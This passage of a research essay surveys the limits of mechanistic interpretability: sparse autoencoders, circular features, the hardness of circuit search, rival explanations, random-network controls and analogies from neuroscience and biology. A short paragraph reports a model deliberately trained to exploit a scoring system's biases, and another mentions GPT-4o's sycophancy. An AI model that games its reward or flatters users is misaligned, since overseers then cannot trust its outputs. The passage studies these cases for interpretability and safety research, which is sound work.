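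This result supports the weak hypothesis, because one direction separates harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly, but it counts against autoencoders, because the autoencoder did not isolate that direction. The probe's direction might still be a mixture of many concepts, and a successful probe does not establish that the model uses the direction. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of the model's own concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would have failed. Or the model may have the right concepts while the autoencoder misses or distorts them. The team could not tell which explanation was right.

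The dictionary did help the team before the comparison began. One of its directions responded to question marks, which led them to notice that only the harmless training prompts contained questions. They corrected the data, and this probably helped the linear probe too. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simple methods could spot such flaws about as well, though they did not rule out that autoencoders are useful for other tasks. Smith and colleagues also cautioned that one failure may just mean that a task suits autoencoders poorly. But they were worried by how rarely anyone had found a task on which autoencoders clearly beat simpler methods, and they gave research on autoencoders a lower priority afterwards.

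### Days of the week on a circle

The experiments with dictionaries mostly test a tool, but Engels and colleagues tested the hypothesis more directly by looking for features that need more than one direction. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation of the axes splits it into parts that are either independent or never active together. A location might split into latitude and longitude, but a position on a circle doesn't, because a point's horizontal coordinate leaves at most two possible heights.

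They searched for such features in the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B by grouping dictionary directions that pointed in similar ways and rebuilding the activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, one group arranged the days of the week in order around a circle. Other groups did the same for the months and for the years of the twentieth century. Mistral had circles for days and months. An autoencoder uses a whole group of directions for one circle because of the sparsity penalty. Two directions are enough to describe any point in a plane, but most points would need both. With many directions spread around the circle, fewer have to be active at once.

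Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circles by asking them questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" Mistral correctly answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions, and Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 and 143 of the same questions. GPT-2 got most of them wrong, so a model can have a circle without being able to calculate with it. In Mistral and Llama, the researchers then changed the position on the circle from one day to another and set everything else in that layer's activations for the word to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer nearly as much as replacing all the activations with those for the other day.

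The circles are evidence against the strong hypothesis if a feature has to be a single direction. Engels and colleagues think the hypothesis can be repaired: activations are still a sparse sum of nearly perpendicular parts, but each part may be a line, a plane or a space with slightly more dimensions. They also point out that the circles are linear in the sense that each lies in a flat plane. The repair seems reasonable, but the amended hypothesis rules out less than the original. Engels and colleagues found few other multi-dimensional features that they could interpret, and they did not know whether such features are rare or their method missed them.

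Two studies from 2026 change how the circles should be interpreted. One of them, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), found that when Llama 3.1 8B is asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February. The model does not add days by rotating around the weekday circle, although the small network of Nanda and colleagues added numbers in much that way.

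Feucht and colleagues established this by locating the part of the activations that held the sum and copying it from one prompt into another. When they copied it from the question about August into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. Such copies produced the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers exactly 100 too large as successes, and never produced a month. Copying the sum from addition problems into month questions also worked. The model had combined the inputs by layer 18, but a circular arrangement of the answers did not appear at that position in the text until layers 22 to 25.

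For addition, layer 18 relies mainly on 28 neurons, about 0.2% of its total. Deleting them reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while deleting all the other neurons in the layer reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons use circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers, instead of the 7 or 12 that would match weekdays or months. So the model still needs features with more than one dimension, but not the ones researchers would have picked based on the calendar. The experiments of Engels and colleagues are compatible with this if their models read the day from the weekday circle and did the arithmetic elsewhere. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model, and they have not worked out how it converts a sum such as 14 into February.

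The other study, *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026), tested whether positions between the days on the circle are meaningful. Engels and colleagues had found that "very late on Monday" shifts Mistral's activations toward Tuesday, which suggested that the circle represents continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim found similar shifts in Llama 3.1 8B, but the largest was about 6 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

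They then gave the model sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the activations for the day along the circle. Moving them halfway to the next or previous day changed the predicted hour by about a minute at most. Moving them the same distance in a different direction, derived from the difference between "early" and "late", made the predicted time 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. The model represents the time of day, but almost entirely outside the plane of the weekday circle.

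Moving activations around the circle early in the network also changed the output unevenly, barely at all near each day and quickly between days. When prompts expressed uncertainty, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the activations moved inward, close to the line from the centre to one of the two days, so they did not fill the gaps between days either.

If Gupta and colleagues are right, the weekday circle is closer to seven separate features than to one continuous variable. This partly supports the simpler picture, since seven features can share a plane as the three features in the triangle do. In a perfectly regular arrangement, neighbouring days would overlap by 0.62. That would cause serious interference if several days were often active together, but a date falls on only one day. The result may not extend to other circles and curves, because weekdays are already separate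 categories. Gupta and colleagues also acknowledge that it is unclear how reliably a lack of sensitivity identifies the states a model uses.

### A curve divided into pieces

Character counts are harder to describe with linear, sparse features, because there are many possible counts and their order matters. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens instead of characters, so it has to add up the tokens' lengths. Gurnee and colleagues found that it represents the running total as a position on a curve that occupies only a few dimensions. Attention heads then twist the curve to help predict the line break.

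A sparse autoencoder divides this curve into pieces. Each direction in a family covers part of the range of counts, and Gurnee and colleagues compare these directions to place cells, neurons that respond when an animal is in a particular location. This makes it harder to defend a catalogue of separate directions as a complete description. Every entry could be correct, one for about 40 characters and another for about 45, and the catalogue would still omit the curve and what the model does with it. A defender can answer that the autoencoder led researchers to the right part of the activations, and that they can put the pieces back together afterwards, as Engels and colleagues did with the circles.

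*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes two ways a dictionary can capture a curved shape. It can contain a few directions that together span the space around the shape, or landmarks spread along the shape. For a circle representing the months, the first method needs only two axes, if their values can be negative, but neither axis means much on its own. The second might use a dozen landmarks, each with an obvious label such as "March", but the labels don't include the order of the months. A standard sparse autoencoder assumes that concepts are directions, so in principle it captures shapes in the first way, although the sparsity penalty can push it toward something more like landmarks.

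The labels can leave out what a direction does even when the direction itself is good. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* repeated the line-breaking study on openly available models. The dictionary directions captured position in the line in fine detail, and some responded most strongly at one position and less on either side. But the automatically written labels often left out these directions' role in counting, so a researcher who relied on them could overlook the counting mechanism even though the dictionary contained its pieces.

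## Can the right explanation be found and recognised?

Even if a network has a short description in terms people can understand, and the available tools can detect its form, researchers still have to find the relevant parts of the network and tell whether their account of them is right.

### Searching for the smallest circuit

A network with 50 neurons has about 10¹⁵ subsets of neurons. A computer testing a million subsets a second would need about 36 years to try them all. Ten more neurons would raise this to over 36,000 years, so researchers need a method that doesn't test every subset.

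Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, investigated whether a reliable shortcut exists for multi-layer perceptrons. In these networks, which transformers contain as components, every neuron feeds every neuron in the next layer. A circuit is sufficient for an input if it gives the same output as the whole network when researchers delete everything else. Adolfi and colleagues proved that deciding whether a given network has a sufficient circuit of at most a given size is NP-hard. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no algorithm can solve every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the network's size.

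The proof turns a problem already known to be hard into a question about circuits. The problem is to decide whether a group of people, some of whom are friends, includes *k* people who are all friends with one another. Adolfi and colleagues showed how to build a four-layer network with one neuron for each person, one for each friendship, and two more. This network has a sufficient circuit of *k*(*k* − 1)/2 + *k* + 2 neurons exactly when the group contains *k* mutual friends. For four friends, that is 12 neurons, with six for the friendships, four for the people and the two extra. A fast method that always found the smallest circuit would also solve the friendship problem, for which nobody knows a fast general method.

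A second paper by Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), extended this to other searches. Finding a small set of neurons whose deletion changes the output is also NP-hard, as is finding a small set whose patched activations carry one input's output over to other inputs. These searches remain hard even in shallow networks. No fast method can guarantee a circuit that exceeds the smallest one by at most a fixed number of neurons, or by as small a percentage as desired. For sufficient circuits, these results don't rule out a looser guarantee, such as a circuit at most twice as large as necessary.

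All this concerns circuits that match the network on one or a few known inputs. A circuit that matches on every possible input is harder to find, because even checking a candidate may take too long. If each input consists of 30 values that are either on or off, there are about a billion possible inputs to check. Adolfi and colleagues think this difference partly explains why circuits that look faithful on test data sometimes fail on other data.

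Some useful searches are easy, however. One starts with the whole network, deletes neurons one at a time, and stops when the output changes. With 1,000 neurons, this takes at most 1,000 deletions. Adolfi and colleagues call the circuit just before the last deletion quasi-minimal. It is sufficient to produce the output, and at least one of its neurons, the last one deleted, is essential, but the others may be useless. They point out that a well-known automated method, published by Conmy and colleagues in 2023, also removes one component at a time, which would explain why it often finds something interesting but not the smallest circuit. The result also depends on the order of deletion. If either of two neurons could do the job alone, the search keeps whichever one it tests last.

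### Why trained networks might be easier

NP-hardness is a worst-case result, meaning that any fast method must fail on some networks. The networks in the proof encode friendship puzzles that nobody would train a network to contain, and trained networks might have regularities that make their circuits easier to find. Adolfi and colleagues accept that this is possible but think the evidence so far is against it, because existing methods often give inconsistent or unfaithful circuits. They also note that the one-input version can be translated into a standard logic problem, which existing solvers handle reasonably well in practice.

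The training of neural networks gives a reason not to treat worst-case results as predictions. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1992 that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network of just three neurons can fit a given set of examples. Engineers can still train networks with billions of weights because they don't need the best possible weights and their data aren't chosen to make training hard. Interpretability researchers may not need the smallest circuit either. Nanda and colleagues found the rotation procedure for modular addition by noticing periodic patterns in the weights, without solving a minimum-circuit problem.

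But the comparison with training is limited because success in training is easier to check. Engineers can measure the network's error on new examples. Researchers who have found a small circuit can check that it reproduces some outputs, but they have no equally simple way to check that it is the mechanism the network uses. The inconsistent results that Adolfi and colleagues cite could arise because the search is hard or because several circuits satisfy the same criterion.

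### Same outputs, different steps

An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it correctly predicts the network's outputs. If its intermediate steps also match the network's intermediate activations, it has what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call explanatory faithfulness.

Suppose a network turns any number *x* into 2*x* + 6. It could add 3 and then double the result (procedure A), or double *x* and then add 6 (procedure B). For an input of 4, the intermediate number is 7 under A and 8 under B, and both return 14. The procedures agree on every input, so comparing inputs and outputs alone cannot show which one the network uses. A researcher can tell them apart by adding 1 to the intermediate number, which raises the output by 2 under A and by 1 under B.

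This test assumes that the researcher knows the units in which the network stores its intermediate number. B's number is always twice A's minus 6. If the researcher may convert the activations with that formula before comparing them, a network that runs A will pass every test for B. Raising the converted number by 1 means raising the stored one by 0.5, which raises the output by 1, as B predicts. Most people would consider "add, then double" and "double, then add" different algorithms, though one could also call them the same explanation in different units. The researcher can't decide between A and B from the activations alone.

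Sun and Toneva (2026) say in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that the field has no precise notion of a valid interpretation. They propose treating two interpretations as equivalent if all their possible implementations are equivalent, and they developed an algorithm that estimates this equivalence for transformers. Counting a network's explanations requires some rule of this kind, because otherwise trivial rewordings would count as competing explanations.

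### How many explanations fit one small network?

Maxime Méloux and colleagues tried to count the candidate explanations in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025). They used networks small enough for a computer to list every candidate. One computes XOR, which returns 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are the same.

They tried both of the field's main strategies. In the first, researchers find a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour, then work out what its parts do. In this one small network, 85 circuits had outputs that never differed from the network's. Together these circuits allowed 45,543 interpretations, an average of about 536 each.

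Researchers using the second strategy start with a candidate algorithm and look for places in the network that could hold its variables. They test a match by patching in the activations that supposedly hold a variable and checking whether the network's output changes as the algorithm's would if that variable were swapped. Interchange accuracy is the share of swaps that give the predicted output. Méloux and colleagues found 159 mappings between algorithm and network with perfect interchange accuracy.

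Some of these explanations may be close variants, but XOR can be computed in different ways. One procedure checks whether at least one bit is 1 and whether both are, and returns 1 if the first check succeeds and the second fails. Another checks whether only the first bit is 1 and whether only the second is, and returns 1 if either check succeeds. When both bits are 1, the first procedure's intermediate variables (the results of its two checks) both equal 1, while the second's both equal 0. An explanation that uses the wrong variables would mislead anyone who wanted to edit the network.

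XOR is an extreme case because it has only four possible inputs, which leaves few observations for ruling out explanations. The count can't be extrapolated to language models, which handle far more inputs but also have far more parts in which to find a match. Méloux and colleagues leave open whether an explanation has to be unique. If the purpose is to predict and control a network, any of several explanations might do. This is less reassuring for a safety case, since two explanations that agree on every tested input can still disagree on a new one.

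### When any algorithm fits

The second strategy is based on a theory called causal abstraction. Under this theory, a network implements an algorithm if some map translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables, and interventions on the activations and the variables always have matching effects. Researchers usually use linear maps, but the definition also allows nonlinear ones.

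Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under reasonable assumptions, any network can be mapped to any algorithm if there is no limit on how complicated the map can be.

Given enough flexibility, a map could read any function of the input from any layer that keeps the inputs distinct. Suppose that a neuron in an untrained network has the value 0.2 for the input 00, 1.7 for 01, −0.4 for 10 and 0.9 for 11, and someone claims that it records whether the two bits differ. No single cut-off works, because the two inputs with differing bits give the highest and lowest values. But the rule "the bits differ if the value is below 0 or above 1" is right for all four inputs. The neuron only gives each input a distinct value, and the rule sorts those values by whether the bits differ.

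Sutter and colleagues confirmed this on language models with random weights. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. The models couldn't do it, yet flexible maps reached 100% interchange accuracy for an algorithm that solves it. A perfect score on this test therefore doesn't show that the network has learned the algorithm, or even that it can do the task.

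One reply is to allow only linear maps, which can't do much computation of their own. There is good evidence that networks represent many features linearly, but if a network doesn't store the relevant variables that way, the researcher may reject the right algorithm. Linear maps also don't guarantee a unique answer, since the formula that made procedure A pass for procedure B was linear. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to trade off a map's accuracy against its complexity, and conclude that causal abstraction needs separate assumptions about how models encode information.

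Another reply is to take the restrictions from a theory of the task, as *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability* proposes for language. In some languages, for example, the vowels in a word must all be pronounced at the front of the mouth or all at the back. Linguists describe this with a variable with two values, and their theory predicts which other sounds should change when the variable does. Researchers could look for this variable in a network, switch it, and see whether the predicted changes follow. This gives the map much less freedom. But it restricts the search to concepts that linguists already have, so it can't help much if the network uses one that is new to them.

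Researchers can also test how much of the map's score comes from its flexibility. They can fit the map on one set of interventions, freeze it, and test it on others. They can also fit an equally flexible map to a random network. If that map scores as well, the score is weak evidence about what the trained network learned.

### Three accounts of networks that learned group operations

A series of papers on one family of small networks shows how explanations can pass reasonable tests and still need revision. The networks learned group operations, a class of tasks that includes modular addition and combining shuffles of five cards. In the card task, the network receives two of the 120 possible shuffles and has to name the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one after the other.

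In 2023 Chughtai, Chan and Nanda published *A Toy Model of Universality*, which generalises the rotation account of modular addition. Mathematicians can represent each element of a group by a matrix, a square table of numbers, such that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining the two elements. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the network stores such matrices for *a* and *b*, multiplies them, and gives each candidate answer *c* a score of the form

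$$\text{score}(c)\propto\operatorname{tr}\left(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c)^{-1}\right)$$

where $\rho(a)$ is the matrix for *a* and tr, the trace, is the sum of the numbers on the table's diagonal. For cards, the simplest matrix has a 1 wherever a card moves from one position to another and a 0 everywhere else. The score is then the number of cards that the candidate puts in the right place. The correct shuffle scores 5, and no other can score more than 3. Chughtai and colleagues supported this account by examining the weights and scores and by deleting parts of the network.

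Stander, Yu and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2024). They studied networks with one hidden layer that had learned to combine shuffles of five or six cards. They found that the neurons sort shuffles into sets called cosets, such as the 24 shuffles of five cards that put the first card in fourth place. If one shuffle moves the first card to third place and the next moves the card in third place to fourth, the combined shuffle belongs to this set. A network could add up evidence from many such checks for each possible answer, without multiplying matrices.

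In the simple card example, these two procedures give exactly the same scores, because adding up the checks for all five cards also counts how many cards a candidate puts in the right place. A formula that matches the network's scores is therefore consistent with both. Inspecting the neurons is more informative, but the two accounts overlap there too, because a function that depends only on which coset a shuffle belongs to can also be written in terms of a few matrices.

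Wu, Jaburi and colleagues re-examined these networks in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2024). They found that the weights draw on finite sets of vectors, and that the group's matrices rearrange the vectors within each set. In the card example, there is one vector for each position, and a shuffle's matrix rearranges the vectors as the shuffle rearranges the cards. This connects the two earlier accounts, since the matrices act on the vectors and each vector picks out cosets.

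Wu and colleagues also tested explanations more strictly, by using them to prove how accurate a network is. Running a card-shuffling network on all 14,400 pairs of shuffles proves its accuracy. A faster proof has to use some explanation of the network to cover many pairs at once, and it must assume the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out. Using their own account, Wu and colleagues produced proofs that were about three times as fast as the full check and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they had trained. They couldn't obtain any useful guarantee using only the earlier accounts.

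The earlier researchers had found real structure, but their evidence was compatible with more than one explanation of how the network used it. For the other 55% of networks, either the new explanation doesn't fit well enough or the proof is too pessimistic, and a low guarantee alone isn't enough to tell which.

### Dead salmon

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain whose activity seemed to track the emotions in the pictures. The analysis tested so many spots that some were bound to match by chance, and the researchers had deliberately not corrected for this.

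In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue that interpretability has a similar problem. They gave BERT, Google's language model, random weights and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. Several patterns in its activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple classifier trained on the activations could predict this better than chance. Causal methods can also produce plausible explanations of random networks, and earlier experiments had found the same for autoencoders.

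Their first remedy is a control. Researchers apply the same method to many copies of the network with random weights and count how many score at least as well as the trained one. With *B* random copies, the p-value is

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of random copies that score at least as well}}{B+1}$$

Méloux and colleagues compared trained models with 20 random copies in three tests. In the first, they trained classifiers on BERT's activations to detect whether film reviews were positive. Every layer of the trained model did far better than random guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. When the classifiers had to identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only the middle layers were distinguishable from the random copies. In the last test, the classifiers predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m, a small open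 language model. Here the random copies kept the trained model's word embeddings, which already contained a good deal of geographic information. The model's final layers still did better than the random copies, so the later processing had added to that information.

BERT may still represent sentiment despite the first result. With 20 random copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. If a single copy does as well as the trained model, the p-value rises to 0.095 and the result is no longer significant. The trained model's advantage over the random copies did grow in later layers. More copies would give a sharper test and let researchers correct for testing several layers, the kind of correction missing from the salmon analysis. A standard correction for 12 layers requires a p-value of about 0.004, which is impossible to reach with fewer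 than 239 copies.

Méloux and colleagues call beating a random network "a very low bar". They trace the deeper problem to non-identifiability, which means that the available observations don't single out one explanation. Their broader remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would first specify which questions the explanation should answer about the network, what forms it may take, and how to measure its errors. The best explanation *e* is then the one with the lowest average error,

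$$L(e)=\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[D\big(q(C),\,S_e(q)\big)\right]$$

where *q* is a question drawn from the chosen set, $q(C)$ is the true answer for the network, $S_e(q)$ is the explanation's answer, and *D* measures how far apart they are. If all the questions are about outputs, "add 3, then double" and "double, then add 6" both have an error of zero. If some ask what happens when the stored number increases by 1, only one of them does.

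On this view, no explanation is correct for every purpose, but once researchers have fixed the questions, the forms an explanation may take and the measure of error, which explanation does best is a matter of fact. Researchers would also report how many alternatives fit about equally well, much as medical researchers report a margin of error for a clinical trial. Méloux and colleagues present this as a tentative framework and do not say which questions to choose. But the framework offers a way to test weak Explanatory Optimism, by permitting only explanations short enough for people to use.

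### Discovered and imposed structure

In *Towards Falsifiable Interpretability Research* (2020), Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos argued that the field relied too much on methods whose results looked intuitively right. One of their examples was saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network's decision. Adebayo and colleagues had found in 2018 that such maps could still look plausible after the network's weights had been randomised. Another example was neurons that respond mainly to one category, such as dogs. These neurons are easy to interpret, but the network may not depend on them. Leavitt and Morcos recommended using intuition to form a hypothesis, then stating it precisely enough that an experiment could disprove it.

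A random network is a good control for structure that comes from the inputs, the architecture or the method of analysis. Which parts to randomise depends on the claim. To show that a model's layers compute something about geography, for instance, researchers should keep the trained embeddings and randomise only the layers, since a fully random network would also lack the information about geography in the embeddings. But researchers can't use a random network to decide between the matrix account and the coset account of the same trained network, because both describe structure that the network acquired in training.

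To test rival explanations against each other, researchers need an intervention for which the explanations predict different results, and they need to write down each prediction before running it. The mapping between each explanation and the activations must also stay fixed, because a researcher who can adjust it afterwards can make either explanation fit the results. Such a test can rule out one explanation, but the remaining one may still be wrong in a way that nobody has thought to test.

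The proofs of Wu and colleagues offer some protection against this, because they assume the worst case for everything an explanation leaves out. A pattern imposed on a network can't give a good guarantee unless it constrains what the network does. However, the worst-case allowances accumulate from layer to layer, so good guarantees are harder to obtain for larger networks. For a large model, researchers can use a weaker version of this test. They replace the activations that should be irrelevant if their explanation is right with activations from unrelated inputs, and measure how much of the behaviour remains.

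## What carries over from neuroscience, biology and physics

Researchers who expect to understand large networks often argue by analogy with sciences that have already analyzed complicated systems, as do some who expect to fail. Brains, organisms and gases all resemble trained networks in some ways, but each analogy works only if the resemblance includes the properties the argument depends on.

### A chip that neuroscience could not explain

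The dead salmon study tested a system with nothing to find. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a system that engineers understand completely, to check whether those methods would recover what the engineers know.

The system was the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. An earlier team had stripped the casing with acid, photographed the silicon and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, which made an exact simulation possible. Jonas and Kording had the simulated chip start up three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated each game as if it were an animal's behaviour. They also knew what a good explanation would look like, because computer science students learn one. The processor fetches an instruction, decodes it, and then, for example, uses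 an adder to sum two stored numbers. The adder is made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes a version of a brain lesion study on a chip running three video games. Each test jammed one transistor in the "on" position and checked whether a game still drew its first frame. Jamming made no difference for 1,565 of the transistors. For 1,560 it stopped all three games, for 200 it stopped two, and for 186 it stopped only one. (The published counts add up to one more than the chip's 3,510 transistors.) It would be misleading to call one of the 186 a Donkey Kong transistor, as a neuroscientist might be tempted to do, because the transistors carry out simple functions, such as part of an addition, that many programs could need. A fourth game might well have needed the same transistor.

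The other methods also found patterns that were real but unhelpful. Some transistors switched more often when the last pixel had a certain brightness, although none of the five that Jonas and Kording showed was directly involved in setting brightness. Average activity in different regions of the chip had rhythms much like those in brain recordings, but these were by-products of the computation. Another method infers influence by testing whether past activity in one region helps predict later activity in another. It correctly found that the registers, which store numbers, affect the accumulator, which holds results, but in Pitfall it missed the influence in the other direction. When the researchers compressed the whole chip's activity into six signals, some matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory, but knowing that a processor has a clock does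 little to explain how it computes.

Jonas and Kording concluded that neuroscientists could understand a microprocessor, but not with their current approaches. More data would not have helped, since the simulation already produced about 1.5 gigabytes per second. The result is a warning about methods, not evidence against the comprehensibility assumption, because the chip has an excellent explanation that the methods didn't reveal.

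Jonas and Kording could read or change any transistor in their simulated chip at any moment, and because the chip was deterministic, they could repeat any intervention exactly. Interpretability researchers therefore can't answer the study just by pointing out that they have the same advantages with their networks. A better reply has to identify something Jonas and Kording lacked. They suggested that lesions would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single arithmetic operation, and that a theory of what to look for would have helped, since someone who knows that processors contain adders can search for one.

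Interpretability researchers sometimes have these advantages. Nanda and colleagues studied a network that only did addition, and they could recognise the trigonometric identities in it. Patching between two prompts that differ in one word can also isolate a step of a larger computation. But much of what a language model does is more like running the game Donkey Kong than like repeated addition. If deleting a neuron stops a model from rhyming, the neuron might represent rhymes, keep track of line endings, or just keep other activations within their normal range.

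### What crude electrodes found in brains

The interpretability researcher Quintin Pope draws a more hopeful lesson from neuroscience. He asks readers to imagine researchers studying alien AI systems with 1960s technology. They can't copy, pause or rerun the systems, and they can insert at most ten electrodes into each one, each too thick to isolate a single circuit. Given the slow progress on artificial networks, one would expect these researchers to learn very little.

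Yet neuroscientists worked under roughly these conditions, and in 1953 James Olds and Peter Milner found that a current through certain regions of a rat's brain acted as a reward. Robert Heath reported similar results in humans a decade later, and according to Pope such stimulation has worked in every vertebrate tested. Brains did not evolve to be easy to read, so Pope infers that capable, readable designs must be fairly common, and that people who deliberately aim for them should be able to do better than evolution.

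The argument applies to existing networks only if they share whatever makes brains accessible to electrodes, and Pope himself lists reasons to doubt that they do. Brain neurons connect sparsely. Widespread computations use more energy than local ones, and brain regions specialise to some extent. Artificial networks usually have dense connections and don't save energy by keeping a computation in one place. Many have also been trained with dropout, which randomly switches off a share of the neurons at each step. If the share is 10%, a concept stored in one neuron disappears a tenth of the time, and a network needs three copies to keep it available 99.9% of the time. These differences weaken the argument more for today's networks than for networks that people could build. Pope also accepts that selective reporting has probably made the brain results look better than they are, and that far more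 work has gone into neuroscience than into interpretability.

One reader objected that clues about what a system is doing differ from a full understanding of how it does it, and doubted that he would ever grasp the concepts the physicist Edward Witten uses in string theory. Pope replied that clues and full understanding are points on one scale. Another reader warned that a brain region can closely match a human concept such as reward without matching it exactly, and that the difference would be disastrous for anyone relying on the match to oversee a superhuman AI. A third objected that human subjects help to calibrate a lie detector by telling truths and lies on request. Pope guessed that getting a model to lie reliably would be much harder at first than with people, but that collecting large amounts of data afterwards would be much easier.

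The most direct objection to the comparison with brains was that brains need redundancy to survive blows and parasites, and that this redundancy is what lets a thick electrode work. Training, on this view, compresses a network into something like the shortest program for its task, and very short programs are notoriously hard to read. Pope answered that training also requires robustness, because every part of a network keeps changing during training and must still produce outputs that the other parts can use. As evidence, he cited a finding that transformers reuse the representations of their input words in later layers.

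Pope's argument and the chip study conflict less than they appear to, because they use different standards of success. Jonas and Kording regarded knowing where a function is located as only a first step, and the reward experiments establish little more than that. Writing more than 60 years after those experiments, they said that neuroscientists still did not generally know how a brain area's outputs depend on its inputs. Research on artificial networks already produces similarly partial results. The linear probe that Smith and colleagues trained on Gemma detected harmful requests almost perfectly, although nobody knew whether or how the model used the direction the probe found. The history of brain stimulation is a good reason to expect more partial results like this, but a much weaker reason to expect a full account of the computation.

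### Are networks easier than organisms?

Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, argues that neural networks should be much easier to understand than living things, which biologists still try to understand, because networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built. The argument is a reply to some sceptics' claims that good performance and interpretability inevitably conflict, or that explanations of complex systems must become too complex to be useful.

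According to this reply, the main obstacles are openness, noise and unfamiliar origins. Removing them certainly helps, because researchers can then repeat a run exactly, which a biologist can't do with a mouse. But the microprocessor was closed, deterministic and fully designed by people, and standard methods still failed on it. Wolfram's Rule 30 is also closed and deterministic, and nobody knows a general shortcut for predicting it. Human design would help if it extended to the mechanisms inside a trained network, but people did not design those. Biologists' persistence is a good reason for ambition, but biologists can persist without believing that they will one day explain most of an organism.

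Potts's other replies defend the usefulness of interpretability more than its prospects of complete success. He answers people who think AI needs results instead of theories by saying that structural engineers need models of wind. He answers those who say that interpretability has not improved AI systems by citing Zeiler and Fergus, who in 2013 used a new method of tracing an image network's decisions to find a better image classifier. He also rejects the idea that interpretability can only lead to hand-crafted designs that simpler methods will overtake as computing power grows. Studying how transformers encode word order, for instance, helped them handle much longer texts, which scaling up the old encoding would not have done.

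Potts concedes much more on safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed the problem from its behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, circuit analysis played no part. Potts wrote that he still had no success story. If his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks, he would rely on adversarial testing in the near term and treat interpretability as a serious long-term investment.

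Anthropic researchers have taken the comparison with organisms furthest. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) notes that evolution produces intricate mechanisms from simple principles, and that training appears to do the same. It compares interpretability tools to a microscope and features to cells, but warns against taking the second comparison too literally, because biologists can define a cell, while features have no settled definition. This matters because two good microscopes should reveal the same cells, but when Paulo and Belrose changed only the random starting weights of their dictionaries, most of the features changed.

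The researchers studied Claude 3.5 Haiku. They first trained a substitute for part of the model, in which 30 million features replace the neurons that process each position in the text. The substitute keeps the original's attention patterns, and error terms correct for its remaining differences from the original on each prompt. For each prompt they studied, the researchers traced which features influenced which others, discarded the minor influences, and grouped related features by hand. The resulting diagram is a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, they suppressed or added groups of features in the original and checked whether its output changed as predicted.

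When Lindsey and colleagues asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it answered "Austin". Their diagram showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". There was also a direct route from Dallas to Austin. They found parallel routes like these on almost every prompt they examined, and biological circuits often have them too.

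Parallel routes make interventions harder to interpret. In another case, researchers had trained a model to exploit the known biases of an automatic scoring system, including a supposed bias toward recipes containing chocolate. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". Features representing the scoring system's biases contributed only weakly to this answer, and routes active for recipes in general contributed more. Yet strongly suppressing the weak features changed the answer to "vegetables". Someone who ran only that experiment could easily have mistaken a minor route for the main one.

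Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from these successes, and even they capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. Their most consistent finding was "massive complexity", even in simple contexts, and they said that only an overwhelmingly large diagram could describe the mechanisms faithfully. They also cautioned that a search that found nothing dangerous would be only modest evidence that a model was safe. The biological analogy fits these results well as a forecast of slow, case-by-case work with better instruments, but it does not support the hope that networks will be easy to understand.

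### Parts that barely interact

Biologists have made progress partly because they can study the parts of an organism more or less separately. In *The architecture of complexity*, the economist Herbert Simon (1962) proposed that complex systems tend to be "nearly decomposable", meaning that interactions within their parts are much stronger than interactions between them.

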